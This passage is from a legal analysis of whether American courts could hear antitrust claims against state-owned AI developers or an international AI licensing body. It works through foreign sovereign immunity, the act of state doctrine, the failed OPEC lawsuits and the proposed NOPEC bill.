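**What the claim is based upon.** Commercial activity in the background of a claim is not enough to defeat immunity. Scott Nelson, an American engineer, was recruited in the United States to work at a Saudi state hospital. He alleged that Saudi agents jailed and tortured him after he reported safety defects. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), the Supreme Court accepted that recruiting staff was arguably commercial but held that his claim was based upon the detention and torture. These were abuses of police power, which private parties do not have, so Saudi Arabia was immune.

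*OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015) made the test stricter. Carol Sachs bought a rail pass online from a travel agent in Massachusetts, then lost both legs after falling onto the tracks in Innsbruck while boarding a train run by Austria's state railway. The Ninth Circuit let her sue because the sale of the pass in the United States was one element of her claim. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that courts must look to the core of a suit, which in her case was what happened in Innsbruck.

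An American company that sues over price-fixing is better placed than Sachs, because it suffers the loss through the sale itself. The developer might argue that the core of the suit is a secret agreement made in Riyadh or Beijing. If the court agreed, the case would fall outside the provision on business carried on in the United States, but the claimant could still rely on the provision on foreign acts that have a direct effect there. An inflated payment from an American customer is plainly a direct effect, and the agreement should also count as commercial because private sellers fix prices too, even though it is illegal.

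**Caps on training compute** are harder to classify because a company or a regulator could set the same limit. Suppose two state-owned developers privately promise each other not to train models above a certain size. Any private developer could make that promise, so it is commercial in nature. Under *Weltover*, it stays commercial even if the companies made it only for safety. A ministry that imposes the same limit by regulation is using a power that no private party has, so it would be immune.

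But a claimant who sued over the private promise would still have trouble showing the direct effect that the FSIA requires. *Weltover* defines a direct effect strictly, as an "immediate consequence", and that definition binds every federal court on immunity, including those in Chicago and New York that read the FTAIA more loosely. A claimant in New York could therefore satisfy the FTAIA and still lose against a state-owned member, because the harm from a model that nobody built is not immediate. Citing the developer's American sales would probably not help, because under *Sachs* a judge would treat the decision abroad not to train the model as the core of the suit.

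Governments can also influence a developer as shareholders. A ministry acts as a private owner would when it votes its shares for a board that favours the cap, or tells the board as its owner to accept the cap, but it acts as a sovereign when it issues a decree. Many real cases would involve both. For example, a decree might set a minimum price for model access, and the state-owned developer might then agree with foreign rivals to charge more than that minimum. In *Nelson*, the Supreme Court expressly left open how to treat claims with both commercial and sovereign elements. A claimant would do well to base the suit on the part of the overcharge that the decree did not require.

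**Granting licences** to build frontier AI would almost certainly be a sovereign act, even if the state charged a fee, because only a public authority can permit what the law otherwise forbids. In *MOL v. Bangladesh* (1984), Bangladesh had licensed an Oregon company to capture and export rhesus monkeys and later revoked the licence. The Ninth Circuit held that Bangladesh was immune because it had been regulating its natural resources. A federal trial court had taken a similar view of OPEC's members in 1979. An excluded developer would therefore be unlikely to succeed in suing a foreign government's ministry for refusing it a licence, even if the ministry acted to protect a cartel. However, a state-owned developer that licenses its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to customers is selling a product.

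### Service, and the constitutional question left open

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. Under the FSIA, it has that power if an immunity exception applies and the claimant has served the court papers as the Act prescribes. To serve a state-owned company, the claimant must use any special arrangement the two sides have made. If there is none, the claimant can deliver the papers to an officer or authorised agent in the United States, or follow an international convention on service. If those methods fail, the claimant can use others, such as having the court clerk post the papers to the company. Service in China normally has to go through the Chinese Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

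The Supreme Court confirmed in *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025) that the FSIA requires nothing further. Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, cancelled a satellite contract with Devas, an Indian start-up, and arbitrators awarded Devas $562.5 million. When investors in Devas tried to enforce the award, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because Antrix lacked "minimum contacts" with the United States, meaning enough dealings with the country to make a suit there fair. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, since the FSIA does not mention minimum contacts.

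The Supreme Court left open whether the Constitution separately requires a defendant like this to have minimum contacts with the United States. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process to every "person", and in *Weltover* the Court assumed without deciding that a foreign state might be one. It found that Argentina had enough contacts because its bonds were in dollars and payable in New York. Several appeals courts have since held that foreign states are not persons for this purpose, but that state-owned companies that run their own affairs may be. A commercially independent developer might therefore have a constitutional argument that its own government lacks.

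That argument became weaker two weeks after *Devas*. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not limit federal courts as tightly as the Fourteenth limits state courts. Steptoe, a law firm that represented Exxon in the Cuban case, takes *Fuld* to mean that proper service under a federal statute is enough, even without minimum contacts. That reading seems too broad, because *Fuld* upheld a statute that Congress had written for two named Palestinian bodies and tied to specific conduct, such as paying the families of people who had attacked Americans.

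The point would matter little to a licensee with American customers, because its contacts with the United States would satisfy any likely standard. It could matter to a state-owned developer that sells nothing to Americans but joins a worldwide cap on compute. However, that developer might well have already escaped the suit because its conduct had no direct effect in the United States.

### Criminal prosecution after Halkbank

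The Justice Department might prefer to prosecute a state-owned cartel member, and the FSIA does not protect the defendant in that case. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the Act covers only civil cases. Halkbank is a Turkish lender majority-owned by the government, according to Banking Dive. Prosecutors had accused it of helping Iran evade American sanctions, partly by moving $20 billion of restricted funds. The two dissenters on this point thought the Act did apply to prosecutions but would have let the case continue under the commercial activity exception.

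The Court sent the case back to the Second Circuit to decide whether the older judge-made law of immunity protected the bank. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that it did not, because the executive branch had decided to prosecute and the charges concerned commercial conduct. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place in October 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). Price fixing by a state-owned AI developer would be at least as commercial as the bank's alleged conduct, so the same reasoning should allow an indictment under the Sherman Act.

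Halkbank's prosecution ended through diplomacy. In March 2026 the bank signed an agreement with the US government under which it stopped transactions that benefit Iran and accepted an outside review of its compliance. It paid nothing and admitted no crime, and a judge dismissed the charges on 17 June. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) reports that the agreement grew out of American efforts, aided by Turkey, to arrange a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas.

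Frontier AI is a similarly sensitive subject between governments. A state that owned an indicted developer could offer concessions on export controls or safety talks if prosecutors dropped the charges. Private plaintiffs would not be bound by that bargain and could continue their own suits, but they would have to deal with the FSIA, which the prosecutors could ignore.

### Could Exxon's victory help an antitrust plaintiff?

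In 2026, the Supreme Court let Exxon sue Cuban state-owned companies without satisfying any FSIA exception. Cuba had seized Exxon's refinery and more than a hundred service stations in 1960 and given them to state companies. Exxon sued under the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets Americans sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated from them. Interest and trebling had raised its claim from about $70 million to over $1 billion. The D.C. Circuit held that Exxon also had to satisfy one of the FSIA's exceptions. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that the Act itself removes the immunity of Cuba's agencies and instrumentalities.

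Justice Kavanaugh gave four reasons in *Exxon*, and he relied on their combined force:

1. The Helms-Burton Act defines the "person" whom a plaintiff may sue to include any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state.
2. Requiring an FSIA exception would have made the right to sue nearly worthless. The relevant exceptions depend on business or effects in the United States, and the same Act kept in place an embargo on most trade with Cuba.
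3. Congress placed these suits under the general statute on federal-question jurisdiction and not under the FSIA's own jurisdictional provision.
4. The President can suspend the right to sue, much as the State Department used to decide on immunity before 1976.

Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, replied that creating a right to sue does not itself remove immunity. Congress had considered amending the FSIA to allow these suits but dropped the amendment after the Justice Department objected. She added that the Helms-Burton Act would still have served a substantial purpose if immunity remained, since it allows suits against private companies that profit from confiscated property. She also suspected that plaintiffs who won would collect little, because the FSIA separately protects a foreign state's assets from seizure. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds Helms-Burton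 Act Abrogates Sovereign Immunity* lists whether plaintiffs can seize those assets as the main question the ruling left unresolved.

An antitrust plaintiff might try to borrow the argument about the word "person". Both the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act define it to include corporations existing under the laws of any foreign country, and a state-owned developer is normally such a corporation. *Pfizer* also treated a foreign government as a "person" when it sues, and the 1982 amendment refers to "any person who is a foreign state". The plaintiff could argue that "person" should mean the same thing for defendants as it does for plaintiffs.

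The argument is unlikely to succeed. *Pfizer* was about states as plaintiffs, and a state that sues does not need immunity. The antitrust definition covers foreign companies in general, most of which are private, and does not mention foreign agencies or instrumentalities. The 1982 amendment helps the defendant, because it makes a foreign state's right to treble damages depend partly on the FSIA's commercial activity exception. Congress evidently assumed that the FSIA would govern antitrust suits against foreign states.

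The other reasons in *Exxon* do not apply to antitrust law either. Antitrust law works well enough with the FSIA in place, since a cartel that sells to Americans will usually fall within the commercial activity exception. The antitrust statutes do not let the president suspend private suits. Timing also counts against an antitrust plaintiff who relies on Congress's grant of jurisdiction over antitrust cases, which came long before the FSIA. The Helms-Burton Act came twenty years after the FSIA and could override it, but a court would expect the FSIA to prevail over the much older Sherman and Clayton Acts because it is the later and more specific law on immunity.

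The majority came close to answering the question. It said that the FSIA ordinarily applies when a plaintiff sues a foreign sovereign under a general cause of action, and it contrasted such laws with the highly unusual wording of the Helms-Burton Act. The dissenters also wrote that most statutory rights to sue are subject to the FSIA, so all nine justices accepted the rule that an antitrust plaintiff would need to avoid. The majority did not even decide whether the Helms-Burton Act removes the immunity of other countries' agencies.

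*Exxon* may help Congress more than it helps plaintiffs under existing law. If the United States joined a licensing regime, Congress could pass a statute that expressly allowed antitrust claims against foreign agencies and instrumentalities holding a licence. After *Exxon*, Congress would not have to amend the FSIA or use particular wording, as long as the statute as a whole made its intention clear.

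### Suing the licensing body

A claimant might also want to sue the body that administers the licences, especially if licensees had used its meetings to reach their agreement. An intergovernmental body would first claim immunity under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives certain organisations "the same immunity from suit" that foreign governments enjoy. The Act covers only organisations in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an act of Congress, and the President must designate each one by executive order. The President can also limit or withdraw the immunity.

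In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that an international organisation's immunity under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 changes with that of foreign governments. The Court rejected the long-standing claim by international organisations that they had kept the almost complete immunity foreign governments enjoyed in 1945. Their immunity is now subject to the exceptions in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), including the one for commercial activity. The corporation, an arm of the World Bank, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, and local farmers and fishermen sued it over pollution.

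The plaintiffs still lost when the case returned to the lower courts, which found that the claim was essentially about the plant's construction and operation in India, not decisions at the corporation's headquarters in Washington. The FSIA's tests would lead to similar results for an AI licensing body. The body would be immune for regulatory acts, such as issuing licences, inspecting data centres and setting binding limits on training. It would be acting commercially if it rented out computing capacity from a shared data centre or sold safety evaluations in competition with private firms. A claimant would still have to connect the claim to the United States, which would be difficult if the body did its work in Geneva and the harm also occurred outside the US.

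Circulating recommended prices for model access would be a borderline case. Trade associations have often done that, so a court could well find it commercial, even if the governments behind the body wanted to keep AI affordable. But if the founding treaty gave the body power to fix prices by binding rule, the activity would look regulatory.

The founding states could avoid these distinctions by writing broader immunity into the treaty. The United Nations has immunity from every form of legal process under its own convention, and the Supreme Court noted in *Jam* that an organisation's charter can provide for more immunity than the 1945 Act does. If the United States stayed out of the regime, the licensing body could not rely on the 1945 Act. If the developers set up the body as a private association, it would have no immunity even if governments had encouraged them to create it, and a court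 could treat it much as the Supreme Court treated the engineers' society in 1978.

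## The act of state doctrine and the failed lawsuits against OPEC

A cartel member without sovereign immunity can still argue, under the act of state doctrine, that an American court must not judge what a foreign government did. The doctrine depends on what the court would have to decide rather than who the defendant is, so even private companies, which never have sovereign immunity, can invoke it. Two appeals courts have used it to reject antitrust claims about the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members agree on how much oil to produce. Both decisions are hard to reconcile with a 1990 Supreme Court ruling, and they probably would not protect an AI cartel.

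### What the doctrine requires

The standard definition of the act of state doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964). In August 1960, Cuba seized the property of a largely American-owned company while a ship was loading sugar that an American broker had agreed to buy from it. To get the ship out of Cuban waters, the broker signed a second contract with a Cuban state bank. It collected the money from its own customer but refused to pay for the sugar. Another Cuban state bank, which had taken over the claim, sued for the proceeds of about $175,000.

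The lower courts ruled against the bank because the seizure had violated international law, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harlan wrote that, under the act of state doctrine, American courts do not inquire into the validity of a recognised foreign government's public acts within its own territory. The courts therefore had to treat the seizure as valid even if it violated customary international law.

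Harlan based this rule on the separation of powers rather than on international law or the text of the Constitution. He reasoned that judges who declared foreign acts invalid could disrupt the work of diplomats. He added that courts have more reason to decide a question if countries broadly agree on the law, if the issue matters little to foreign relations, or if the government that acted no longer exists.

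Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on the Act of State Doctrine* sets out several limits on the doctrine. It covers only official acts that a government has completed on its own territory. In *Alfred Dunhill v. Cuba* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Cuban agents had not performed an act of state when they simply refused to refund money paid to them by mistake. Four justices, one short of a majority, wanted to exclude all purely commercial acts. A foreign government can waive the doctrine, and Congress can change it by statute, as it did after *Sabbatino* for some seizures of property.

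### The machinists' union against thirteen governments

On 28 December 1978, as Williams recounts, the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers filed an antitrust suit in Los Angeles against OPEC and its thirteen member states. The union's members worked in industries that used petroleum, and they bought petrol themselves. The union alleged that the price of crude oil had risen more than tenfold since five countries founded OPEC in 1960, and that the member states had fixed it. It asked for treble damages and an injunction.

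No defendant appeared. The governments did not accept that an American court had power over them. In an ordinary case the union could have won by default, but the FSIA forbids a default judgment against a foreign state unless the claimant proves its case with satisfactory evidence. Judge Hauk therefore held a trial without the defendants. Economists and experts on international relations testified, and outside groups supplied arguments for the absent side. Hauk also invited the US government to give its view, but it declined.

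Before the trial began, the judge dismissed OPEC itself from the case. The appeals court later attributed this to improper service, but a newspaper report from the time, Press' *Oil price suit fails* (1979), gives a different reason, that OPEC was neither an instrument of a state nor an international organisation in the legal sense. The judge also relied on *Illinois Brick* to dismiss the damages claim, because the union's members had not bought oil directly from the defendants. That left only the request for an injunction against the thirteen states.

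In September 1979, Judge Hauk of the Central District of California ruled for OPEC's member states in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC*, mainly on the ground of sovereign immunity. The union argued that the states' conduct was commercial because they had agreed on prices, as private companies also do. The judge described the same conduct as a sovereign state setting the terms on which others could remove a prime natural resource from its territory, which only a government could do. He added that foreign states were not "persons" who could be sued under the Sherman Act, and that the union had not shown that OPEC's conduct proximately caused higher American prices.

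The judge had taken his approach to immunity partly from Antonin Scalia, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, who represented an Indonesian business group that supported dismissal. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, Scalia argued that almost any government activity looks private if a court describes it in general terms, and sovereign if the description is specific enough. For example, a court could describe the same act as "hiring employees", which any company does, or as "employing diplomats", which companies don't do. He suggested that judges should choose the description that keeps them away from matters sensitive to foreign governments.

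When the union appealed, Scalia represented the OPEC states themselves and added the act of state doctrine to their defence. The Ninth Circuit relied on that argument alone in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC* (1981), and did not decide whether the states were immune. It said that judges must ignore a government's purpose under the FSIA but may consider it under the act of state doctrine, and that the OPEC states were pursuing what they saw as their public interest. Oil was nearly the only source of income for many of them.

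The Ninth Circuit gave two further reasons. First, any ruling might harm American diplomacy. If the court granted an injunction, it would be telling foreign governments how to profit from their own oil. If it ruled that OPEC was lawful, it would strengthen OPEC's bargaining position should Congress or the President later decide to condemn the cartel. Second, countries did not agree that cartels were wrong. OPEC's supporters had pointed out that governments often limit output, as when the United States paid farmers not to grow wheat and Japan held back production of televisions and cars to maintain prices.

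That last reason is weaker now, because well over a hundred countries have competition laws, and nearly all of them forbid private cartels. But governments still openly agree on how much oil to sell, and few countries treat that as a breach of competition law.

### Kirkpatrick separates validity from legality

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine nine years later in *W. S. Kirkpatrick & Co. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp.* (1990). An American company had won a contract to build and equip a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base and paid a "commission" of 20% of the contract price, which went to Nigerian officials as bribes. A losing bidder found out and sued under several laws, including the Robinson-Patman Act, an antitrust statute. The winning bidder argued that the suit would require a court to find that Nigerian officials had acted corruptly, which would embarrass Nigeria.

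The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. The doctrine matters only if the outcome depends on whether a foreign official act has legal effect. The losing bidder wanted damages for the bribes, not cancellation of the contract, and a court could award damages while assuming that the contract was valid. The Court added that the doctrine creates no exception for cases that "may embarrass foreign governments".

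The Supreme Court also limited how judges may use the *Sabbatino* factors, which the Ninth Circuit had relied on in the OPEC case. Judges may consider diplomacy and international consensus as reasons not to apply the doctrine in a case it would otherwise cover, but not as reasons to extend it to a case in which nobody disputes the validity of an official act. The Court rejected the Justice Department's request for a more flexible test that would have let courts dismiss especially sensitive cases.

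Scalia, by then a Supreme Court justice, wrote this opinion. Two years later he wrote *Weltover*, which defined commercial activity in a way that undercuts the 1979 ruling he had won for the OPEC states.

Transnational Litigation Blog argues that, because of these two opinions, both defences in the machinists' case would now fail. Under *Weltover*, a government acts commercially when it does something private parties can also do, such as buying boots for its army. Limiting the output of a natural resource is therefore commercial, since private producers can do it too. Under *Kirkpatrick*, the union could have asked a court to find that the OPEC states had broken American law without asking it to declare any production quota invalid.

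The argument about the act of state doctrine is convincing. The argument about immunity is less certain, because *Weltover* distinguishes a state that participates in a market from one that regulates it, and OPEC's members do both. A national oil company that pumps less oil acts like any other producer, while a ministry that orders every company in the country to pump less, including private ones, is regulating. The union would have had the stronger argument on immunity if it had sued the state oil companies instead of the states.

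The union would still have had three other problems. It could not have recovered damages, because its members were indirect purchasers. It would have had to prove that OPEC caused the price increases, and Judge Hauk thought, after a full trial, that it had not. Courts have also not settled whether a foreign state is a "person" that can be sued under the Sherman Act, although a state-owned company clearly is one. An American business that bought model access directly from a state-owned AI developer would face none of these problems.

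### Later courts divide

Lower courts have not all followed *Kirkpatrick*. The ruling most favourable to a state-backed cartel is the Fifth Circuit's *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011). American petrol retailers had sued oil companies including Saudi Aramco, Venezuelan-owned Citgo and the private Russian company Lukoil. They alleged that the companies had helped OPEC's members to fix prices, mainly by limiting crude oil production.

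Some of the retailers had tried to keep OPEC out of the case by alleging an agreement among commercial companies and not naming OPEC or its members as conspirators. But their complaint still referred to "countries" cutting production, and it repeatedly quoted a man who was both Venezuela's oil minister and the president of its national oil company. The court concluded that the retailers were really attacking decisions by governments. The complaint also alleged a separate agreement to restrict refining. That claim might have survived on its own, but the complaint gave no details, and the court rejected it under *Twombly*.

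Eleven foreign governments filed briefs supporting the companies. So did the US Departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Justice, which warned that the suit could disrupt oil imports, discourage foreign investment and damage cooperation against terrorism and nuclear proliferation. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case mainly under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain disputes to Congress and the President. The court found all six signs of a political question listed in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), any one of which can be enough for dismissal. These signs include the Constitution's assignment of the matter to another branch, a lack of workable legal standards, and the risk of embarrassing conflicts between branches.

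In *Spectrum Stores, Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corp.*, the court reasoned that presidents had dealt with oil-producing states through diplomacy for more than 35 years, that a ruling either way would interfere with that policy, and that the American military needs oil. As an alternative ground, it held that the act of state doctrine barred the suit, because any relief would in effect order foreign governments to change how they used their own resources. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, according to SCOTUSblog.

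Neither ground is as strong as it looked in 2011. The opinion never mentions *Kirkpatrick*, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Rejects Act of State Doctrine in Antitrust Case* points out, and instead follows the machinists' case. *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) weakened the political question ruling. The parents of a boy born in Jerusalem relied on a statute that let them have Israel recorded as his birthplace on his passport, and the government argued that only the President could decide the matter. The Supreme Court held that judges could decide whether the statute was constitutional, even though the answer affected foreign policy. An antitrust plaintiff also relies on a statute, so it can argue that applying the Sherman Act is ordinary work for a court.

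The Ninth Circuit had a chance to reconsider its OPEC ruling in *Sea Breeze Salt, Inc. v. Mitsubishi Corporation* (2018). Mexico owned 51% of ESSA, the world's largest producer of solar sea salt, and Mitsubishi owned the rest. ESSA had long sold only to Mitsubishi. A new director began signing contracts with other distributors, but ESSA dismissed him in late 2014 and stopped filling their orders. Two of the companies that lost their supply alleged that ESSA and Mitsubishi had conspired to restore the monopoly.

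The court dismissed the case under the act of state doctrine. It held that a state-owned company can perform an act of state, because the doctrine depends on the nature of the act, not on who performs it. Mexico's constitution gives the nation ownership of salt deposits formed by sea water, and ESSA produced 90% of the country's salt exports. A decision to sell nearly all of that salt through one buyer was therefore a policy about natural resources. The doctrine also protected Mitsubishi, a private company.

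This case is the closest precedent for a developer like Humain, in which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund also owns 51%. A claimant can win the argument about immunity and still lose the case. The court agreed that ESSA's conduct fell within the FSIA's commercial activity exception, but then held that the same conduct was too sovereign for a court to judge. Those conclusions are hard to reconcile, because private mining companies routinely sign exclusive contracts, and the fact that ESSA's covered most of a country's exports shows only that ESSA was large.

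The Ninth Circuit seems to have known that its reasoning could be applied too broadly. It ended by saying that courts should not dismiss every case that involves a state-owned company, or even every such case in an industry related to natural resources. It limited its holding to a policy on how to dispose of essentially all of Mexico's salt.

The Second Circuit took the opposite view in *Celestin v. Caribbean Air Mail, Inc.* (2022). People in the United States with relatives in Haiti alleged that Haitian presidents had conspired with phone and money-transfer companies to raise prices. A presidential order set a minimum price of 23 cents a minute for incoming international calls, of which 5 cents went to the government. Two central bank circulars added a $1.50 fee to each transfer of money or food. The government said the money would pay for schools, but the plaintiffs said that the education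 programme did not exist and that $26 million had gone missing.

The trial judge had dismissed the case because deciding it would require judging whether Haiti's official acts were proper. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that an act can be valid, meaning that it has legal effect, and still be unlawful, meaning that somebody broke a duty. A court could accept that the order and the circulars were binding in Haiti and still find that the companies had broken the Sherman Act by agreeing on prices. In a footnote, the court said that *Spectrum Stores* appeared to conflict with *Kirkpatrick*, and it listed *Sea Breeze* among the decisions that commentators had criticised for the same reason.

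The difference would matter to licensees. Suppose three developers agree to charge at least $10 per million tokens, then persuade a ministry to put that figure in a decree. Under *Celestin*, the decree is valid, so the ministry can fine anyone who charges less at home. But American customers can still sue the developers over their agreement. A separate defence, foreign sovereign compulsion, covers whether the decree excuses developers that had no choice but to obey it.

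In Chicago, the Seventh Circuit would probably allow part of the same claim. In *Mountain Crest v. Anheuser-Busch InBev* (2019), a small Wisconsin brewery claimed that larger brewers had limited its beer exports to Ontario through agreements with the province's alcohol agency. The court refused to consider whether the agency's rules broke American antitrust law, but it let the brewery sue its rivals for conspiring to obtain them. The customers in the example could therefore sue over the developers' plan to obtain the decree, but not over the decree itself.

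*Celestin* gives the better reading of *Kirkpatrick*. Under the other reading, a foreign measure protects defendants whenever a court would have to call the measure anticompetitive. *Kirkpatrick* itself also accepted that persuading a foreign government to pass a discriminatory law can form part of an antitrust claim. But *Sea Breeze* binds the federal trial courts in California, where several leading American developers and many of their customers are based, so a claimant with a choice would do better to sue in New York.

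Plaintiffs who get past the act of state doctrine can still lose. When *Celestin* went back to the trial court, a new judge dismissed the antitrust claims because the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough facts to show a conspiracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Rejects Forum Non Conveniens Motion in Haiti Price-Fixing Case* reports that the evidence consisted of two circulars and two videos. At most, that evidence showed that a president had met unnamed people three times to discuss a fee.

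### Two suits that never got past OPEC's front door

Two other suits against OPEC failed because the plaintiffs could not serve OPEC with the court papers. Prewitt Enterprises, which sold petrol in Birmingham, Alabama, sued the organisation in 2000. The court clerk posted the papers to OPEC's headquarters in Vienna, and OPEC ignored them. In 2001 the judge entered a default judgment and, for one year, forbade OPEC to limit oil production. OPEC then hired lawyers, and the judge withdrew the order.

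The Eleventh Circuit held in 2003 that OPEC had never received valid service. Austria's agreement with OPEC on its headquarters allows people to serve legal papers there only if the secretary general consents, and he had not. The plaintiff, Prewitt, also asked to use another method, but the court would not approve one that bypassed Austrian law.

Freedom Watch, a conservative American advocacy group, tried again in 2012. It had the papers delivered by hand in Vienna and sent them through the Austrian post. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that neither method was valid service, but told the trial judge to consider service through OPEC's lawyers in the United States. The judge refused to allow it, and the case ended.

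No American court has held that OPEC's conduct is lawful under antitrust law. The suits against OPEC failed for different reasons, several of which would not help an AI developer.

| Lawsuit | Why it failed | Would the same ground help an AI licensee? |
|---|---|---|
| *Machinists*, claim for damages (1979) | The union's members were indirect purchasers | No, if the claimant bought access directly |
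| *Machinists*, claim for an injunction (1979) | The states were immune and were not "persons"; no proximate cause | Unlikely for a company that sells to Americans |
| *Machinists*, on appeal (1981) | Act of state doctrine | Doubtful after *Kirkpatrick*, and weakest in New York |
| *Prewitt* (2003) | No valid service on OPEC | No for a company; possibly for a licensing body |
| *Spectrum Stores* (2011) | Political question; act of state doctrine in the alternative | Possibly, if governments made the agreement themselves |
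| *Freedom Watch* (2014) | No valid service on OPEC | No for a company; possibly for a licensing body |

The service cases matter most for an international body that administers licences. If its host country promised that nobody could serve papers at its headquarters without the body's consent, a claimant might never be able to start a case against it, however commercial its conduct. A developer has no such agreement with a host country.

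### NOPEC

Members of Congress have been trying since 2000 to remove these obstacles for oil. Looper discusses several bills from that period, including the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act, or NOPEC, which later Congresses kept reviving. The wording has changed over the years, but the recent Senate version would make four changes:

1. **A new offence.** The bill would amend the Sherman Act to make it illegal for a foreign state, or its agencies, to act with others to limit the production of oil or gas or to fix their prices, if this has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect in the United States. That would settle the question of whether a foreign state is a "person", since the offence would name foreign states expressly.
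2. **No immunity.** The bill would add an exception to the FSIA, so that a court would not have to decide whether production quotas are commercial.
3. **No judicial abstention.** Courts could not refuse to decide a case because of the act of state doctrine, foreign sovereign compulsion or the political question doctrine.
4. **Government enforcement only.** The Justice Department alone could sue. Senator Arlen Specter, a sponsor of an earlier version, said that this left the decision to the executive branch.

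The third change is the most open to challenge. The act of state doctrine is judge-made federal law, so Congress can override it. But the Fifth Circuit treated the political question doctrine as a constitutional limit on the courts, which Congress cannot remove by statute. This may not matter much in practice, because the court objected that the Sherman Act gave it no workable standard for judging agreements between governments and that private plaintiffs were contradicting the President's policy. Under NOPEC, Congress would have supplied the standard, and the President's own Justice Department would be the plaintiff.

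The bill has often had wide support in Congress. The House of Representatives passed it by 345 votes to 72 in 2007, and again in 2008 as part of a wider bill on petrol prices. The House Judiciary Committee approved versions by voice vote in 2019 and 2021. In May 2022, with oil prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 17 votes to 4. But the full Senate did not take it up, and no version had become law by December 2026. Any bill still pending from the 2025–2026 Congress lapses when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

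Opponents fear retaliation above all. The American Petroleum Institute, the main lobby for the US oil industry, has warned that other countries could act against American companies and interests abroad. Reuters reported in 2019 that Saudi officials had discussed selling oil in currencies other than the dollar if NOPEC passed. Other governments could also copy the law and apply it to the United States, which has paid its own farmers to grow less.

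Supporters of NOPEC can answer that the Justice Department would not have to sue anyone, and would presumably weigh the likely retaliation before suing. This is a fair reply to the fear of lawsuits, but not to the fear that other countries would copy NOPEC, because foreign prosecutors would decide whether to sue under those laws.

Another objection is that prices would become less stable. OPEC's members say that before they coordinated, oil prices fluctuated and they sold a finite resource too cheaply. In 2022 the energy minister of the United Arab Emirates warned that weakening the system could raise prices by 200% or 300%. The objection has some merit, because producers that hold back output have spare capacity to use in an emergency. But a stable price can still be much too high, and private cartels also claim to stabilise prices. The Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse from the oil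 companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

President George W. Bush's administration accepted the diplomatic objection, saying in 2007 that the United States should pursue its energy goals by negotiating with oil-producing countries rather than suing them. In 2022 the Biden White House also expressed concern about unintended consequences. The bill's supporters have the stronger case on this point, at least in theory. If only the Justice Department can sue, the President can threaten a suit in negotiations and drop it in return for higher production. The main difficulty is that voters would ask the President to sue whenever petrol prices rose, and refusing would be politically damaging.

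NOPEC covers only petroleum and natural gas, so it would not apply to AI. Congress could use it as a model for a law on state-backed developers, but would have to decide how to treat agreements that the United States had joined. NOPEC's sponsors never faced that question because the United States is not a member of OPEC.

### Is computing capacity like oil?

The decisions that favour defendants depend heavily on the special position of natural resources. The 1979 court cited United Nations resolutions, which the United States had supported, on each country's right to control its resources. The Ninth Circuit relied on the Mexican constitution and on earlier cases about oil concessions, uranium and Bangladeshi monkeys. A licensee relying on these precedents would have to show that it was dealing in something comparable to a natural resource.

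Computing capacity is a poor match for oil. Companies buy chips on a world market, often from another country, and manufacturers can make more. Using chips does not deplete a country's supply, so OPEC's argument about saving a finite resource from being sold too cheaply does not apply. Private developers also decide every day how much capacity to install and how much to offer customers. If state-backed developers agreed to ration theirs, that would look like the everyday commercial decision that the plaintiffs in *Sea Breeze* said they were challenging.

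A government should not be able to gain the doctrine's protection just by passing a law that declares computing capacity a national resource. The Mexican constitution helped ESSA, but salt was already a mineral deposit on Mexican territory. If a label in a statute were enough, a state could turn cars or medicines into natural resources, and the Ninth Circuit's warning that its decision was narrow would mean nothing.

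Electric power is closer to oil, especially where it comes from a country's own rivers, gas or uranium. A government that decides how much of its gas goes to data centres is making a choice about natural resources. If that choice limits the supply of AI, an American customer would have little chance of challenging it in the Ninth Circuit. But the act of state doctrine would protect only the allocation of power. If developers received enough electricity to serve more customers but agreed with each other not to, they could not attribute that agreement to their government's energy policy.

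Model weights resemble intellectual property more than minerals. They are information, which anyone with access can quickly copy to another country. The act of state doctrine can still apply to them, but for the reason given in *Sabbatino* rather than those in the OPEC cases. In 2016 the Second Circuit accepted as valid the transfer of trademark rights from the Russian state to a state enterprise by decree, but left open whether the defendants had infringed the trademarks under American law.

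A court would probably treat weights the same way. If a government nationalised a developer and gave its weights to a state company, an American court would have to accept that the state company owned the copies in that country, but not the price that the company then agreed with its competitors. A refusal to let weights leave the country would be easier to defend, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that Kazakhstan's licensing of uranium exports was a sovereign act.

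The doctrine also covers only acts that a state carries out within its own territory. The Fifth Circuit noted that a country's decision about how much oil to extract takes place entirely within its borders. The same is true of a decree that caps the size of training runs in domestic data centres. A minimum price for customers in Texas is different, because the seller has to collect it in the United States.

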